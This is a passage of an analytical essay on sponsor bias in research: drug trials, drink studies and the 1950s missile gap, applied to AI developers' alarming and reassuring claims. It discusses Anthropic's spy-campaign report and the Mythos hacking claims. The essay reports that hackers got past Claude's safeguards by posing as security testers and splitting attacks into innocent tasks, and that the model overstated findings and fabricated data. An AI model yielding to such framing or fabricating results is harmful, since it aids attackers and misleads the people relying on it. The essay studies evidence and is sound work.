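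A quality checklist can miss sponsor influence. A company could compare its new painkiller with too low a dose of an old one, run the trial flawlessly, and get the result it wanted. The trial would pass because the bias comes from the choice of baseline, which is made before the steps the checklist covers.

Cochrane concludes that sponsorship by the manufacturer "leads to" more favourable results, but this kind of comparison can't support such a strong claim. Nobody assigned funders to the trials at random, whereas economists did randomise who paid pollution auditors in an experiment in Gujarat. Companies might get more favourable results because they are good at choosing which drugs to test.

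These explanations differ greatly in how often a favourable result is right. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that half of all drugs work, and that independent trials are favourable for 90% of the drugs that work and 10% of those that don't. Of 100 such trials, 50 will be favourable, and 45 of those will be right. A risk ratio of 1.27, which here means about 64 favourable results in 100 company trials, is compatible with both explanations. If the companies test the same mix of drugs and all the extra favourable results come from drugs that don't work, only about 70% of the favourable results are right. If the companies run their trials as honestly as everyone else but two-thirds of the drugs they test work, they will get nearly the same number of favourable results, and about 95% of those will be right.

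Sponsored studies don't always report larger effects. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* examined animal experiments on statins, a class of heart drug, and found larger benefits in the studies without industry money. Yet 18 of 19 studies with industry money reached conclusions that favoured the drug, compared with 21 of 28 without it. Those counts are small enough for chance to explain the gap, but they are another reason to read a study's results separately from its conclusions.

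### What the sevenfold figure compares

People who write about sponsor influence often quote a much larger number, from research on soft drinks, juice and milk. Lesser, Ebbeling and colleagues (2007), in *Relationship between Funding Source and Conclusion among Nutrition-Related Scientific Articles*, collected 206 articles on the health effects of these drinks. They compared the 24 funded only by industry with the 52 that declared only non-industry funding, leaving out those with mixed or undeclared funding.

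The researchers took good precautions against their own biases. Two judged whether each article's conclusion was favourable, unfavourable or neutral without seeing its title, authors or sponsors. A third classified the sponsors without seeing the conclusions. These precautions were worth having because one of the team's affiliations was the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group that campaigns against sugary drinks.

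None of the 16 industry-funded experiments on people or human tissue reached an unfavourable conclusion, while 7 of the 19 without industry money did. Across all types of article, the odds of a favourable conclusion were 7.61 times as high when industry paid for everything as when it paid for nothing. The odds here are the number of favourable articles for each unfavourable one, with neutral articles left out.

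If half of independent articles reached favourable conclusions, an odds ratio of 7.61 would mean that 88% of industry's articles did, which is less than twice the share. Lesser and colleagues blurred this difference between odds and probability when they wrote that industry's articles were "four to eight times more likely" to favour the sponsor. The estimate is also very imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.27 to 45.73, which in the same example would put industry's share anywhere from 56% to 98%.

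In more recent medical data, the odds ratio is again larger than the ratio of probabilities. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 279 of 303 trials funded only by industry (92%) and in 85 of 106 with industry and other funding (80%). The odds of a favourable result were 2.9 times as high with industry-only funding, but the share of favourable results was only 1.15 times as high.

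In *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?*, a commentary on the drinks study, Katan (2007) considered the study careful but gave two reasons why the association need not be due to bias. First, five of the articles were about outbreaks of food poisoning, and industry had funded none of them. They made independent research look harsher, though no company had turned the work down or distorted it. Second, companies naturally pay for studies of products that they expect to look good. A reader responding to the BMJ's *Influential nutritional research often funded by industry, study finds* (2007) similarly objected that the researchers had raised the possibility that companies choose promising research to fund, but hadn't tested it.

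Katan still regarded that choice as "the start of a slippery slope". He thought the next steps were choosing doses and control treatments that suit the product, then leaving unwelcome data out of the abstract or press release, and finally accepting a contract that lets the sponsor veto publication. He said there were indications of all of these but few hard numbers. He also disclosed a reason to speak well of industry, which was that he and his colleagues had discovered the effect of trans fats on heart disease risk with expertise from Unilever, a food company.

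In response to the objection that every scientist is biased, Lesser and colleagues argued that biases from pet theories and political opinions tend to cancel out over time because they point in different directions. A company's money, they said, always pushes the same way. This seems right for drinks research, and the distinction matters a great deal for AI, where sponsors' interests differ.

### The missile gap

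The missile gap resembles AI threat assessment more closely than a drug trial does. After the Soviet Union announced in August 1957 that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and launched the first satellite that October, many Americans came to believe that the Soviets would soon have far more ICBMs than the United States. But the United States had more by 1961, and probably as early as 1959, according to Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a history published by the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA).

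The agencies that estimated Soviet strength had different budgets at stake. The Air Force's bombers and missiles competed for money with Army and Navy programmes, and a large Soviet missile force would strengthen the Air Force's claim, while the CIA bought no missiles. By August 1960 the agencies had worked through the evidence together but still disagreed. The figures below are their estimates of Soviet ICBM launchers, followed by what later analysis showed. The mid-1961 estimates appear in *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), a memorandum for a senior CIA official.

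| Date | Army and Navy | CIA | Air Force | Later count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1961 | 50 | 150 | 200 | 4 |
| Mid-1963 | 200 | 400 | 700 | 91 |

The State Department has published a later estimate that also puts the number of launchers for the first type of Soviet ICBM at four, all at one complex.

Honest uncertainty explains a lot of this. In the joint estimate of August 1960, now public as the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, the agencies admitted they had too little direct evidence to determine the scale of Soviet production. They had identified no operational launch site beyond the test range, so they argued from what they thought Soviet leaders wanted. The Air Force believed the Soviets wanted outright military superiority, which would require many missiles. The Army's intelligence chief thought the failure to find launch sites was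 itself evidence, and that ignoring it led to "unrealistic over-estimation". Intelligent people could have reached either view without considering budgets.

Everyone's estimate was also too high, including those of the services that stood to lose from alarm. For mid-1961, the lowest estimate was more than 12 times the later count, while the highest was only 4 times the lowest. The error that all the agencies shared was therefore bigger than anything their different interests could have added. They had all been watching the Soviets test their first ICBM, and none of them knew that Soviet leaders had decided to build very few of that cumbersome model and wait for a better one. (For mid-1963 the comparison goes the other way. The lowest estimate was about twice the count, and the highest was 3.5 times the lowest.)

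The State Department's estimate also fits poorly with a theory based on budgets. Its intelligence director had no weapons to buy either, but his figure for 1961 was between the CIA's and the Air Force's, and closer to the Air Force's. Chance alone would make the Air Force's figure the highest of the three one time in three. The Navy's interest is not entirely clear, because it was developing the Polaris missile submarine, and a Soviet threat to airfields was a good argument for putting missiles at sea.

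Uncertainty doesn't fully explain the differences between the services' estimates. In early 1960 the Air Force had a list of suspected launch sites that it hadn't shared with the other agencies. When it handed the list over, a joint working group assessed about 95 locations and confirmed only one, the known test range. The Army and Navy then cut their estimates for mid-1961 from about 140 to 50, while the Air Force raised its own from 185 to 200. Spy planes had not covered much of the country, but a search that finds nothing new should still normally lower an estimate at least a little.

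Better evidence arrived in 1961, mainly from satellites. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) records that in September the other agencies cut their estimate of current strength to between 10 and 25 launchers, while the Air Force dissented with an estimate of about 50. One of the Air Force's reasons was that the Soviet Union's aggressive foreign policy indicated a substantial missile force. This is a weak argument because a country with few missiles can act aggressively as a bluff. For mid-1963, the Air Force predicted 250 launchers and the other agencies predicted 75 to 125, and the count was 91.

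The Air Force lowered its estimate from 200 to 50 in response to strong evidence, but that was still at least double the other agencies' estimate, and its forecast for mid-1963 was nearly three times the count. Most plausibly, ignorance made the range of respectable estimates very wide, and the Air Force's interests helped keep its estimates at the top of that range. One episode can't show how much of the difference was due to money and how much to a sincere belief about Soviet aims, which officers whose job was to fight a nuclear war might have held anyway.

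The histories also had a sponsor, the CIA. Joan and John Bird, both retired CIA analysts, attributed the "most egregious exaggerations" to the service likely to benefit and credited the CIA with resolving the problem, in a CIA publication. An earlier draft, CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968), asserts that the intelligence estimates "contributed" to the crisis but did not cause it, a convenient view for an agency that helped write them. Readers don't have to rely on either account for the numbers, because the original estimates are public, including the dissents.

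### What researchers have measured in AI

There are good figures for how often industry is involved in AI research. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 58,687 papers on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, and used authors' stated affiliations to identify those who worked for companies. Just under 28% of the papers had at least one company author, as did more than a third of those from 2024. Only 2.7% had company authors alone, so most of the papers with company authors were collaborations with universities.

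*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and co-authors, 2025) examined funding acknowledgements in about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share acknowledging industry funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Among papers from 2018 to 2022, 12% of those with industry funding were highly cited, compared with 4% of those with other funding and 2% of those with none. Industry-funded papers also cited one another slightly more than other papers did, and cited more recent work.

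Estimates of how common sponsorship is depend heavily on whether you count funding acknowledgements or company authors. In language processing, about 11% of papers acknowledged industry funding, but about a third of papers at the field's two biggest conferences had a company author, though the periods don't match exactly. A company that pays a researcher's salary has at least as much influence as one that gives her a grant, so counting only acknowledgements misses much of the sponsorship. Gnewuch and Ruas treat their figures as a lower bound.

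Neither study recorded what the papers concluded. Higher citation rates could mean that companies fund better work or can afford bigger experiments, so these rates don't show that the findings favor the companies. Bosten and Kleinberg leave it to future research to test whether authors with company ties present their findings differently, and suggest comparing the same authors before and after they join a company. The earlier work that Gnewuch and Ruas review covers authors' affiliations and financial ties, researchers' moves from universities to companies, and differences in topics, values and citations. One of those earlier studies found that 59% of papers on the ethical and social effects of AI in leading journals had an author with financial ties to a big technology company, but that figure doesn't show whether the ties affected the findings.

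So none of this work gives a figure for AI research comparable to Cochrane's 1.27. Bosten and Kleinberg use evidence from other fields to explain why conflicts of interest might skew findings, including the Cochrane review and the study of drinks. They repeat the drinks study's odds ratio as "7x more likely".

### What carries over to AI threat assessments

The 1.27 figure from medicine is an average over drug sponsors who nearly all want to show that their product works. An AI developer may want its model to look dangerous or safe, depending on the audience and the moment, so it would be a mistake to mark down every developer's report by that amount. Averaging over such developers can also hide their influence completely, because opposite biases can cancel out.

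Suppose independent assessors would call 50 of every 100 models dangerous, developers about to launch would call 35 dangerous, and developers about to raise money would call 65 dangerous. The two groups of developers together would call 100 of 200 models dangerous, so their overall risk ratio would be 1. A researcher who sorted reports only by whether industry paid would find no influence, although the two groups would have risk ratios of 0.7 and 1.3.

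The remedy is to sort reports by what each sponsor wanted at the time, before looking at the findings. Lesser and colleagues did this by noting whether each drinks company would gain from a favourable or an unfavourable conclusion. When one company had funded an article that criticised a rival's product, they counted its unfavourable conclusion as favourable to the sponsor. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias*, which examines reviews of artificially sweetened drinks, similarly separates reviews funded by the sweetener industry from those funded by its competitors. Three of the four reviews with sweetener industry funding had favourable results, compared with 1 of 23 without industry funding. Four reviews is a very small sample, however, and even perfect sorting of AI assessments would leave small groups, because a handful of companies publish most of the important ones.

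AI research also lacks a good comparison group. Medical researchers can often compare a company trial with an independent trial of a similar drug that measured similar outcomes. Outsiders rarely get to test an AI model under the conditions its developer used, and when they do, their tests may measure something else.

The gap between results and conclusions probably carries over to AI, because people who write a developer's safety report, like those who write up a company's drug trial, have to summarize numerical results in words their employer will read. Quality checklists would probably fail to detect sponsor influence in AI too, since a test can be as well run as a blinded drug trial and still use a baseline that favors the developer. The effect might well be larger in AI, because assessors have more freedom over what to test and how to interpret the results, but that is a guess.

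The missile gap dispute ended because satellites could eventually count Soviet launchers. An AI threat assessment can be harder to check because it often predicts what would happen without safeguards. If the developer then adds safeguards, the prediction never gets a fair test, and an assessor who overestimated the threat, as the Air Force did with Soviet missiles, might never find out.

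## Did developers' alarming claims hold up when outsiders checked them?

Alarming claims are easiest to check when they concern an attack that has already happened or a model that already exists, and Anthropic has made a prominent claim of each kind. In November 2025 it reported that hackers had used its AI model, Claude, to carry out most of a spying campaign. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said was so good at hacking that it did not plan to release the model to the public. Outsiders have learned far more about Mythos than about the spying campaign, mainly because Anthropic gave them more to test.

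### The GTG-1002 spying campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful break-ins. The hackers got past Claude's safety training by pretending to work for security firms testing their clients' defences. They also divided the attack into small tasks that looked innocent in isolation.

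The most striking claim was that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work by itself. In Anthropic's account, people chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting a network to breaking into it, and Claude did nearly everything else. Anthropic based the percentage on the operation's tempo, the number of requests and the patterns of activity. At its peak, the campaign reached several operations a second, faster than anyone could type them.

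Speed shows that the hacking was automated, but a conventional scanner can send thousands of requests without any AI. Anthropic could also see what the hackers asked Claude to do, which is much better evidence than speed, but it published none of those exchanges.

It's also unclear what the percentage measures. Anthropic applied it to "tactical operations" in one place and "tactical work" in another, and put the human share at 10 to 20% of "total effort". In one of its examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. People did between 1% and 14% of the work in these examples if it is measured by time, but all of it if it is measured by decisions to go ahead. Neither measure counts the time the hackers spent building the software that directed Claude.

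The report has no baseline either. If "a handful" means four or five, the hackers got into about one target in seven, but nobody outside the group knows how many they would have broken into without Claude.

Anthropic undercut its own headline by disclosing that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data" during the attacks. Its results included passwords that didn't work and publicly available information presented as important discoveries, so the hackers had to check them. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The disclosure went against Anthropic's interests because it made the model look less impressive to customers and less frightening to legislators.

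Other conclusions went beyond the evidence. Anthropic wrote that less experienced groups with fewer resources could now potentially carry out large attacks of this kind. The claim may be true, but this case only weakly supports it, because Anthropic described the attackers as well-resourced and professionally coordinated.

### The missing indicators of compromise

*Indicators of compromise* are traces an attacker leaves, such as network addresses, domain names and the digital fingerprints of malicious files. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that investigators usually publish such evidence so that other defenders can look for signs of the same attack. Publishing it also lets those defenders check the investigators' account. A security company could have searched its customers' records for GTG-1002's addresses and reported what it found.

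Anthropic's report included no indicators of compromise and didn't explain why. Anthropic said it had shared information with the authorities, industry partners and affected organisations, but everyone else had to rely on its account. A company can have good reasons to withhold such details, including the privacy of victims and a continuing investigation.

Many outsiders did not accept Anthropic's claims about cyberattacks automated with Claude. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) reported that some researchers called the story "made up" and others called it overstated. In heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, the security researcher Daniel Card called it a "marketing stunt". The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quoted a consultant who complained that Anthropic had advertised how useful its AI was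 to intruders without giving defenders any indicators of compromise. According to CyberScoop, Kevin Beaumont, who had also ridiculed the ransomware paper from MIT Sloan, criticised the lack of transparency and said the techniques were all off-the-shelf and already detectable.

The complaint about transparency was right, and nothing in the report answers it. The charge of marketing concerns Anthropic's motive, not whether the break-ins happened. The point about familiar techniques is true but doesn't contradict Anthropic, which had written that the hackers relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools. Anthropic thought the attack was new because it needed so little human labour. Beaumont concluded that the practical impact on defenders should "likely" be zero. That could be right for any single well-defended network but wrong overall, if needing less labour lets attackers try many more networks.

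Later evidence has weakened one objection to Anthropic's account of September 2025. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* reports that sceptics had found AI agents unable to perform multi-step tasks without human input. Five months later, UK AISI observed a model complete a simulated 32-step attack by itself. But that model was newer than any the hackers could have used, so its success doesn't prove Anthropic's account.

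### What Anthropic's 2026 report added

In September 2026, Anthropic published much more detail that outsiders could check. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. Several of its accounts of hacking include sections on indicators of compromise or attackers' network addresses. It also names malware and gives aliases and a web domain that one criminal group used.

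Some of the cases also connect to other people's work. Anthropic linked one group of Russian spies to a group that others had already described publicly. It noted that Microsoft had published a report in July 2026 on a method those spies used, sending malware to hotel guests through the Wi-Fi. In another case, about propaganda in the Central African Republic, researchers at All Eyes on Wagner tipped off Anthropic and independently confirmed who was involved.

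None of this fills the gaps in the earlier account. Anthropic wrote that the method it documented in November 2025 had since spread to every class of attacker it investigated, but its section on hacking offers no new evidence about GTG-1002 itself. It also called the campaign "suspected" state-sponsored, although in 2025 it had called the group Chinese state-sponsored without that qualification. The change may only be looser wording. A company's later reports cannot independently corroborate its earlier ones.

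In the 2026 report, Anthropic wrote that AI agents "performed nearly all of the work" in one theft of customer data, but again didn't say how it measured the work. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, so readers can't tell from them how common such attacks are.

Two of the report's findings do support the sceptics. None of the hacking operations relied on a technique new to defenders, which is close to what Beaumont said about GTG-1002. Several of the most serious break-ins also came from operations in which a person directed every step. The share of the work done by AI, even if Anthropic measured it correctly, is therefore a poor guide to how much harm an attack does.

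It is reasonable to believe that hackers used Claude in a real campaign, because Anthropic had the records and has since described similar cases in more detail. The 80 to 90% figure deserves much less confidence, and no one can test it until Anthropic explains how it counted.

### What Anthropic claimed about Mythos

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an *exploit* is a working way of using it. On 7 April 2026 a team at Anthropic, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, wrote that Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 had turned a set of flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When the team repeated the experiment with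 Mythos, it succeeded 181 times. (The test left out some of the browser's defences, as a footnote acknowledges.)

The team also claimed to have found thousands of other serious vulnerabilities. Outsiders couldn't inspect most of these, because over 99% were still unfixed and publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. This was a good reason for secrecy, though the secrecy also spared the team some outside scrutiny. Carlini and colleagues admitted that it made some of their claims hard to verify.

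They offered two partial substitutes. One was a list of 15 *hashes*, short codes that a computer calculates from a document. Once Anthropic publishes a document, anyone can recalculate its hash and confirm that the company already had that document in April. Carlini and colleagues promised to publish each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. Until then, a hash shows nothing about the contents, and the team noted that the files could be empty. Even if all 15 documents are genuine, that wouldn't show that thousands of others are.

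The other substitute was a review by security contractors, who gave the flaw the same severity rating as Claude in 89% of 198 reports. Carlini and colleagues calculated that, if this rate held for the remaining reports, they had found over a thousand more critical vulnerabilities. But the contractors worked for Anthropic, and the company usually sent them the most severe findings first, so the 198 reports may not resemble the rest.

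People who argued about Mythos often conflated three claims: that the model can do what Anthropic described, that only this model can do it, and that it is too dangerous to release. Evidence for one claim may not support the others.

### Could Mythos carry out attacks?

The best outside evidence comes from UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It describes a simulated 32-step takeover of a company network, which AISI estimated would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos completed the takeover in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had completed it. Mythos completed an average of 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It also succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking challenges that no model could complete before April 2025.

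The simulated company was easy to attack, though, because it had no staff defending the network and often lacked the security tools a real company would have. The model also wasn't penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The test confirms that Mythos could carry out a long attack without help, but not the claim about every major operating system and browser, which the simulated network wasn't designed to test.

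AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version, tested a month later, completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, that alone is weak evidence of improvement, because two equally good versions would differ by at least three successes about a quarter of the time. But the newer version also succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at a second simulation, of an industrial system, which no model had completed before.

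The public argument was confused because there were two versions of Mythos. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that some testers had compared OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos and found the two very close. Anthropic's partners had received a stronger version. People who said Mythos was no better than GPT-5.5 were often right about the version they had in mind.

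Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined about 15 hacking benchmarks, most of which test the ability to build exploits. It estimated that the version given to partners was 7 months ahead of the existing trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The estimate for GPT-5.5 was 3 months, with an interval of 1 to 5. This is good evidence of a large advance in building exploits, but it isn't fully independent. Epoch took some scores from Anthropic's and OpenAI's publications, and one of the four benchmarks that contributed much of the gain was Anthropic's.

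Epoch was less sure about Mythos's ability to find vulnerabilities. It counted the serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations and found 142% more than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. The increase coincided with the arrival of Mythos, but also with a surge in spending. Anthropic gave partners up to $100 million in credit for using its models under Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software. Companies that search much harder will find more flaws even if their tools haven't improved. Separating the two effects would require giving an older model the same budget on the same code.

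### Why isolated code makes an easier test

Security companies soon reported that ordinary models could find the flaws Anthropic had showcased. The best-known experiment appears in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* by Stanislav Fort, the founder of AISLE, a company that runs its own AI system for finding and repairing vulnerabilities. Fort cut out the small piece of code containing a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, added an explanation of what the code did, and gave both to eight small or cheap models. All eight found the flaw. He then tried a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, a related system known for its security. Only one model explained it fully, and another classified the code as sound.

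Giving a model the right piece of code is a big hint, because the model no longer has to choose where to look and the question implies that there is something to find. Fort's prompts often also hinted at the kind of mistake. In a real search, the model would have to look through a huge amount of code, most of it harmless, without reporting a flaw every time something looked odd.

Fort's own results show why false alarms matter. After a reader challenged him, he gave seven of the models the FreeBSD code from before and after its repair. They detected the flaw in all 20 runs on the original code, but also called the repaired code faulty in 13 of 19 runs.

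A perfect detection rate tells us little about how useful a searcher is, because it doesn't count false alarms. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that one in 1,000 pieces of code has a serious flaw. A searcher that catches every real flaw but also flags 13 of every 19 sound pieces would raise about 684 alarms per 1,000 pieces, and only one would be right. If it flagged just 1% of the sound pieces, it would raise about 11 alarms, which someone could check in an afternoon. The figure of 684 is likely too high, because models probably flag repaired code by mistake more often than ordinary code, since it still resembles the faulty version.

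Building exploits also helps with finding flaws, because a working exploit shows that a reported vulnerability is real. Cloudflare, one of Anthropic's partners, found that Mythos hedged less than its staff were used to, gave clearer steps for reproducing a problem, and left them with less work to decide what to fix.

Anthropic's costs also show the difference between searching for a flaw and recognising one. The run in which Mythos found the OpenBSD flaw cost under $50, but it was one of about a thousand runs that cost nearly $20,000 in total. Carlini and colleagues pointed out that the smaller figure makes sense only with hindsight, which Fort's models had from the start.

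Fort anticipated this objection. He argued that a well-designed system narrows the search before it uses a model, and that cheap models can compensate for lower intelligence with wider coverage. This is a fair point about how to build a product, and Anthropic also divided its search by asking each copy of Mythos to focus on a different file. But the experiment left out the narrowing step, so it can't show that cheap models are good enough for the whole job. Fort acknowledged this, and wrote that Mythos was almost certainly capable "to an outstanding degree".

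Sceptics tended to drop his caveats. The essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* notes that they widely cited AISLE's work as proof that Anthropic had greatly overstated what Mythos could do. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* had a similarly confident headline, but the article said Mythos might still have an edge in building exploits.

Two other companies ran less guided tests, both with Opus 4.6. In Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, testers told the model which file to examine. The model divided the file into chunks, and separate copies of it examined the chunks and could also look at the rest of the code. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) first gave the model whole files with a plain request to find the vulnerability, then gave it only the faulty code. Together, the tests show how much the model's success depends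 on what it is given.

| What Opus 4.6 received | Tester | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole file, with a plain request | Semgrep | Never its main finding, though it corrected itself in 7 of 8 runs | 0 of 8 |
| The file in chunks, with access to other files | Vidoc Security | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Only the faulty piece | Semgrep | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8, but a full explanation in only 1 |

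Semgrep reported that none of its five models could find the two flaws without very revealing hints. Vidoc's results suggest that this understates what public models can do, because Opus 4.6 found both flaws when allowed to work through the file in chunks. A plain request is a weak way to test what a model can do. Semgrep said it was following Anthropic's method, but Anthropic had also let Mythos run the software and test suspected flaws.

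Vidoc's workflow split the FreeBSD file into 42 chunks, but its write-up doesn't report how many false alarms came from the 41 that didn't contain the showcased flaw. The public models also did less well on other examples. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all three of its runs, and both models only partly identified flaws in two other programs, FFmpeg and wolfSSL.

### Who gained from the replications?

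The replicators had commercial interests too. Each reached a conclusion that suited its own product.

AISLE sells a system that can use many different models, and Fort concluded that the system matters more than the model. Vidoc concluded that the hard part is checking and prioritising what models find, and recommended its own service for this. Semgrep sells software that scans code with both conventional methods and AI. It found that conventional filtering followed by an AI model worked better than a model alone, and acknowledged that this result was "not unwelcome". Elsewhere, Semgrep claimed that its combined product finds up to eight times as many real flaws as models do by themselves.

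These interests probably influenced the choice of experiment more than the reported results. A company that wants to show that cheap models are good enough has a reason to test them on isolated code, and one that sells filtering has a reason to test models without it. The results are fairly easy to check because the vulnerabilities are public, AISLE released its transcripts, and anyone can pay to use the same models. So although every party had something to sell, readers can trust these small experiments more than Anthropic's much larger claim about thousands of undisclosed flaws.

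In a later Semgrep test, *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos*, Mythos came 15th out of 17 at finding one type of flaw, and an open-weight model did better for $4.29 a run. Semgrep disclosed two differences that make the ranking hard to interpret. It scored Mythos with an AI judge and the others with fixed matching rules, and Mythos was looking for many types of flaw at once.

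### Could only Mythos do it?

Anthropic never quite claimed that only Mythos could find serious vulnerabilities. In its technical post, Carlini and colleagues wrote that Opus 4.6 and other companies' models were already "extremely competent" at this, and that with Opus 4.6 they had found serious flaws almost everywhere they looked. They put Mythos "in a different league" from Opus 4.6 at building exploits. The replications therefore mostly refuted a claim that the post had already rejected. Readers could understandably miss this, because a restricted programme to protect the world's software suggests that nobody else has anything similar.

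Fort had better evidence than his experiment on isolated code. In the same article he wrote that AISLE had found over 180 vulnerabilities that outsiders had validated, in more than 30 projects. These vulnerabilities included all 12 flaws repaired in one security release of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. AISLE had used models from various companies for this work, which it started in mid-2025, long before the announcement of Mythos. In the comments on *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, he told a critic that people were confusing his "toy experiments" with this record. The record is more persuasive because it comes from real searches. But it measures AISLE's whole system, including its human expertise, so it can't show how well any one model would do alone.

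The widely used data-transfer tool curl is a useful test because its developers had already scanned it with several AI tools. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, wrote on his blog, daniel.haxx.se (2026), about a Mythos scan of 178,000 lines of code. According to Epoch, the scan produced one real vulnerability of low severity and four false positives. Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos was any more advanced at finding problems than the earlier tools.

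Epoch inferred that those earlier tools had already found everything Mythos would have found. Mythos may instead have missed some flaws. AISLE later reported that curl had 12 newly confirmed vulnerabilities awaiting publication, including more than one that AISLE had found itself. If those flaws were in the code that Mythos scanned, there were still flaws left to find. AISLE was advertising its own product in making this comparison, but others can check the vulnerabilities' dates once they become public.

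Mythos had a stronger claim to being unique at building exploits than at finding flaws. Anthropic said Mythos had built a working exploit of the FreeBSD flaw without human help, and neither AISLE nor Vidoc produced one. Fort's models suggested plausible approaches, but nobody tried them. Semgrep, which had no stake in flattering Anthropic, wrote in its paper *Mythos* that the biggest advance was in generating exploits, not detecting flaws.

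Mythos's lead didn't last long. GPT-5.5 completed AISI's 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the first version of Mythos that AISI tested, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that both averaged around 22 steps. The stronger version of Mythos was still ahead at that point. By September, OpenAI was reporting that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, one of the benchmarks on which Mythos had stood out. A company's accurate claim that only its model has some ability can be out of date by the end of the year.

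### Was it too dangerous to release?

In February 2019, OpenAI set a precedent by withholding the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, because it feared people would use it to mass-produce deceptive writing. It released smaller versions first and published the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

Anthropic argued for giving Mythos only to selected partners so that they could repair important software before similar models became widely available. Carlini and colleagues expected AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, but thought attackers might have the advantage at first. They still hoped to offer models of this class to everyone once they had better safeguards.

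Testing the model's abilities isn't enough to judge whether this was wise, which also depends on how many capable attackers don't already have a good enough model, how well safeguards work, and how quickly companies fix reported flaws in their software. AISI's results are evidence about the danger to small, weakly defended networks, but AISI didn't estimate how many attacks a public release would cause.

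Sceptics pointed out that OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 without a catastrophe. This is weak evidence against the most frightening predictions, because Epoch judged GPT-5.5 to be considerably worse at building exploits than the version of Mythos that partners received, and stolen data can take months to come to light. Epoch forecast that if Mythos's abilities became widely available, companies would have to repair vulnerabilities much faster to avoid a big increase in successful attacks. That is a serious problem, but prepared companies could partly avoid it, so the forecast gives some support to delaying the model's release and much less to keeping it private indefinitely.

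Critics called the announcement fear-mongering, an accusation David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had made against Anthropic the previous autumn. The restriction advertised the model's power and gave large companies a reason to work closely with Anthropic. But Anthropic also gave up sales to everyone else, so the restriction is better evidence than a press release that the company believed its own warning, though it doesn't show that the warning was correct.

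## Does the evidence support developers' reassuring claims?

Developers publish most of their reassuring claims in *system cards*, the reports that accompany new models and describe their abilities, risks and safeguards. These claims are harder to support than alarming ones. Anthropic could back its warnings about Mythos with a working exploit, which outsiders could try to reproduce. A developer that wants to show that its model can't help a terrorist can only point to failed attempts, which may have failed because the testers did a poor job.

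### From a test score to an acceptable risk

The usual argument starts with a dangerous capability, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon. The developer can't test this directly, so it chooses an easier task that any model with the dangerous capability should manage, such as answering questions about why a laboratory procedure went wrong. If the model does badly on that task, the developer concludes that it lacks the dangerous capability and that releasing it is an acceptable risk.

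A model that fails an easier task probably can't do a harder one that depends on the same skills, just as a pupil who can't add fractions almost certainly can't do calculus. But this conclusion is unsafe if weak elicitation kept the model from showing what it can do, or if the evaluators never decided what score counts as a fail, because then almost any score could.

A high score on an easy test doesn't show whether a model has a dangerous capability, just as a pupil who adds fractions perfectly may or may not know calculus. The developer should then run a harder test or admit that the question is open. A developer with a launch date may instead dismiss the score, for example by pointing out that answering questions is very different from doing laboratory work. That's true, but it shows only that the model might be safe, which is weaker than the developer's claim that it is safe.

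### What the 2025 reports left out

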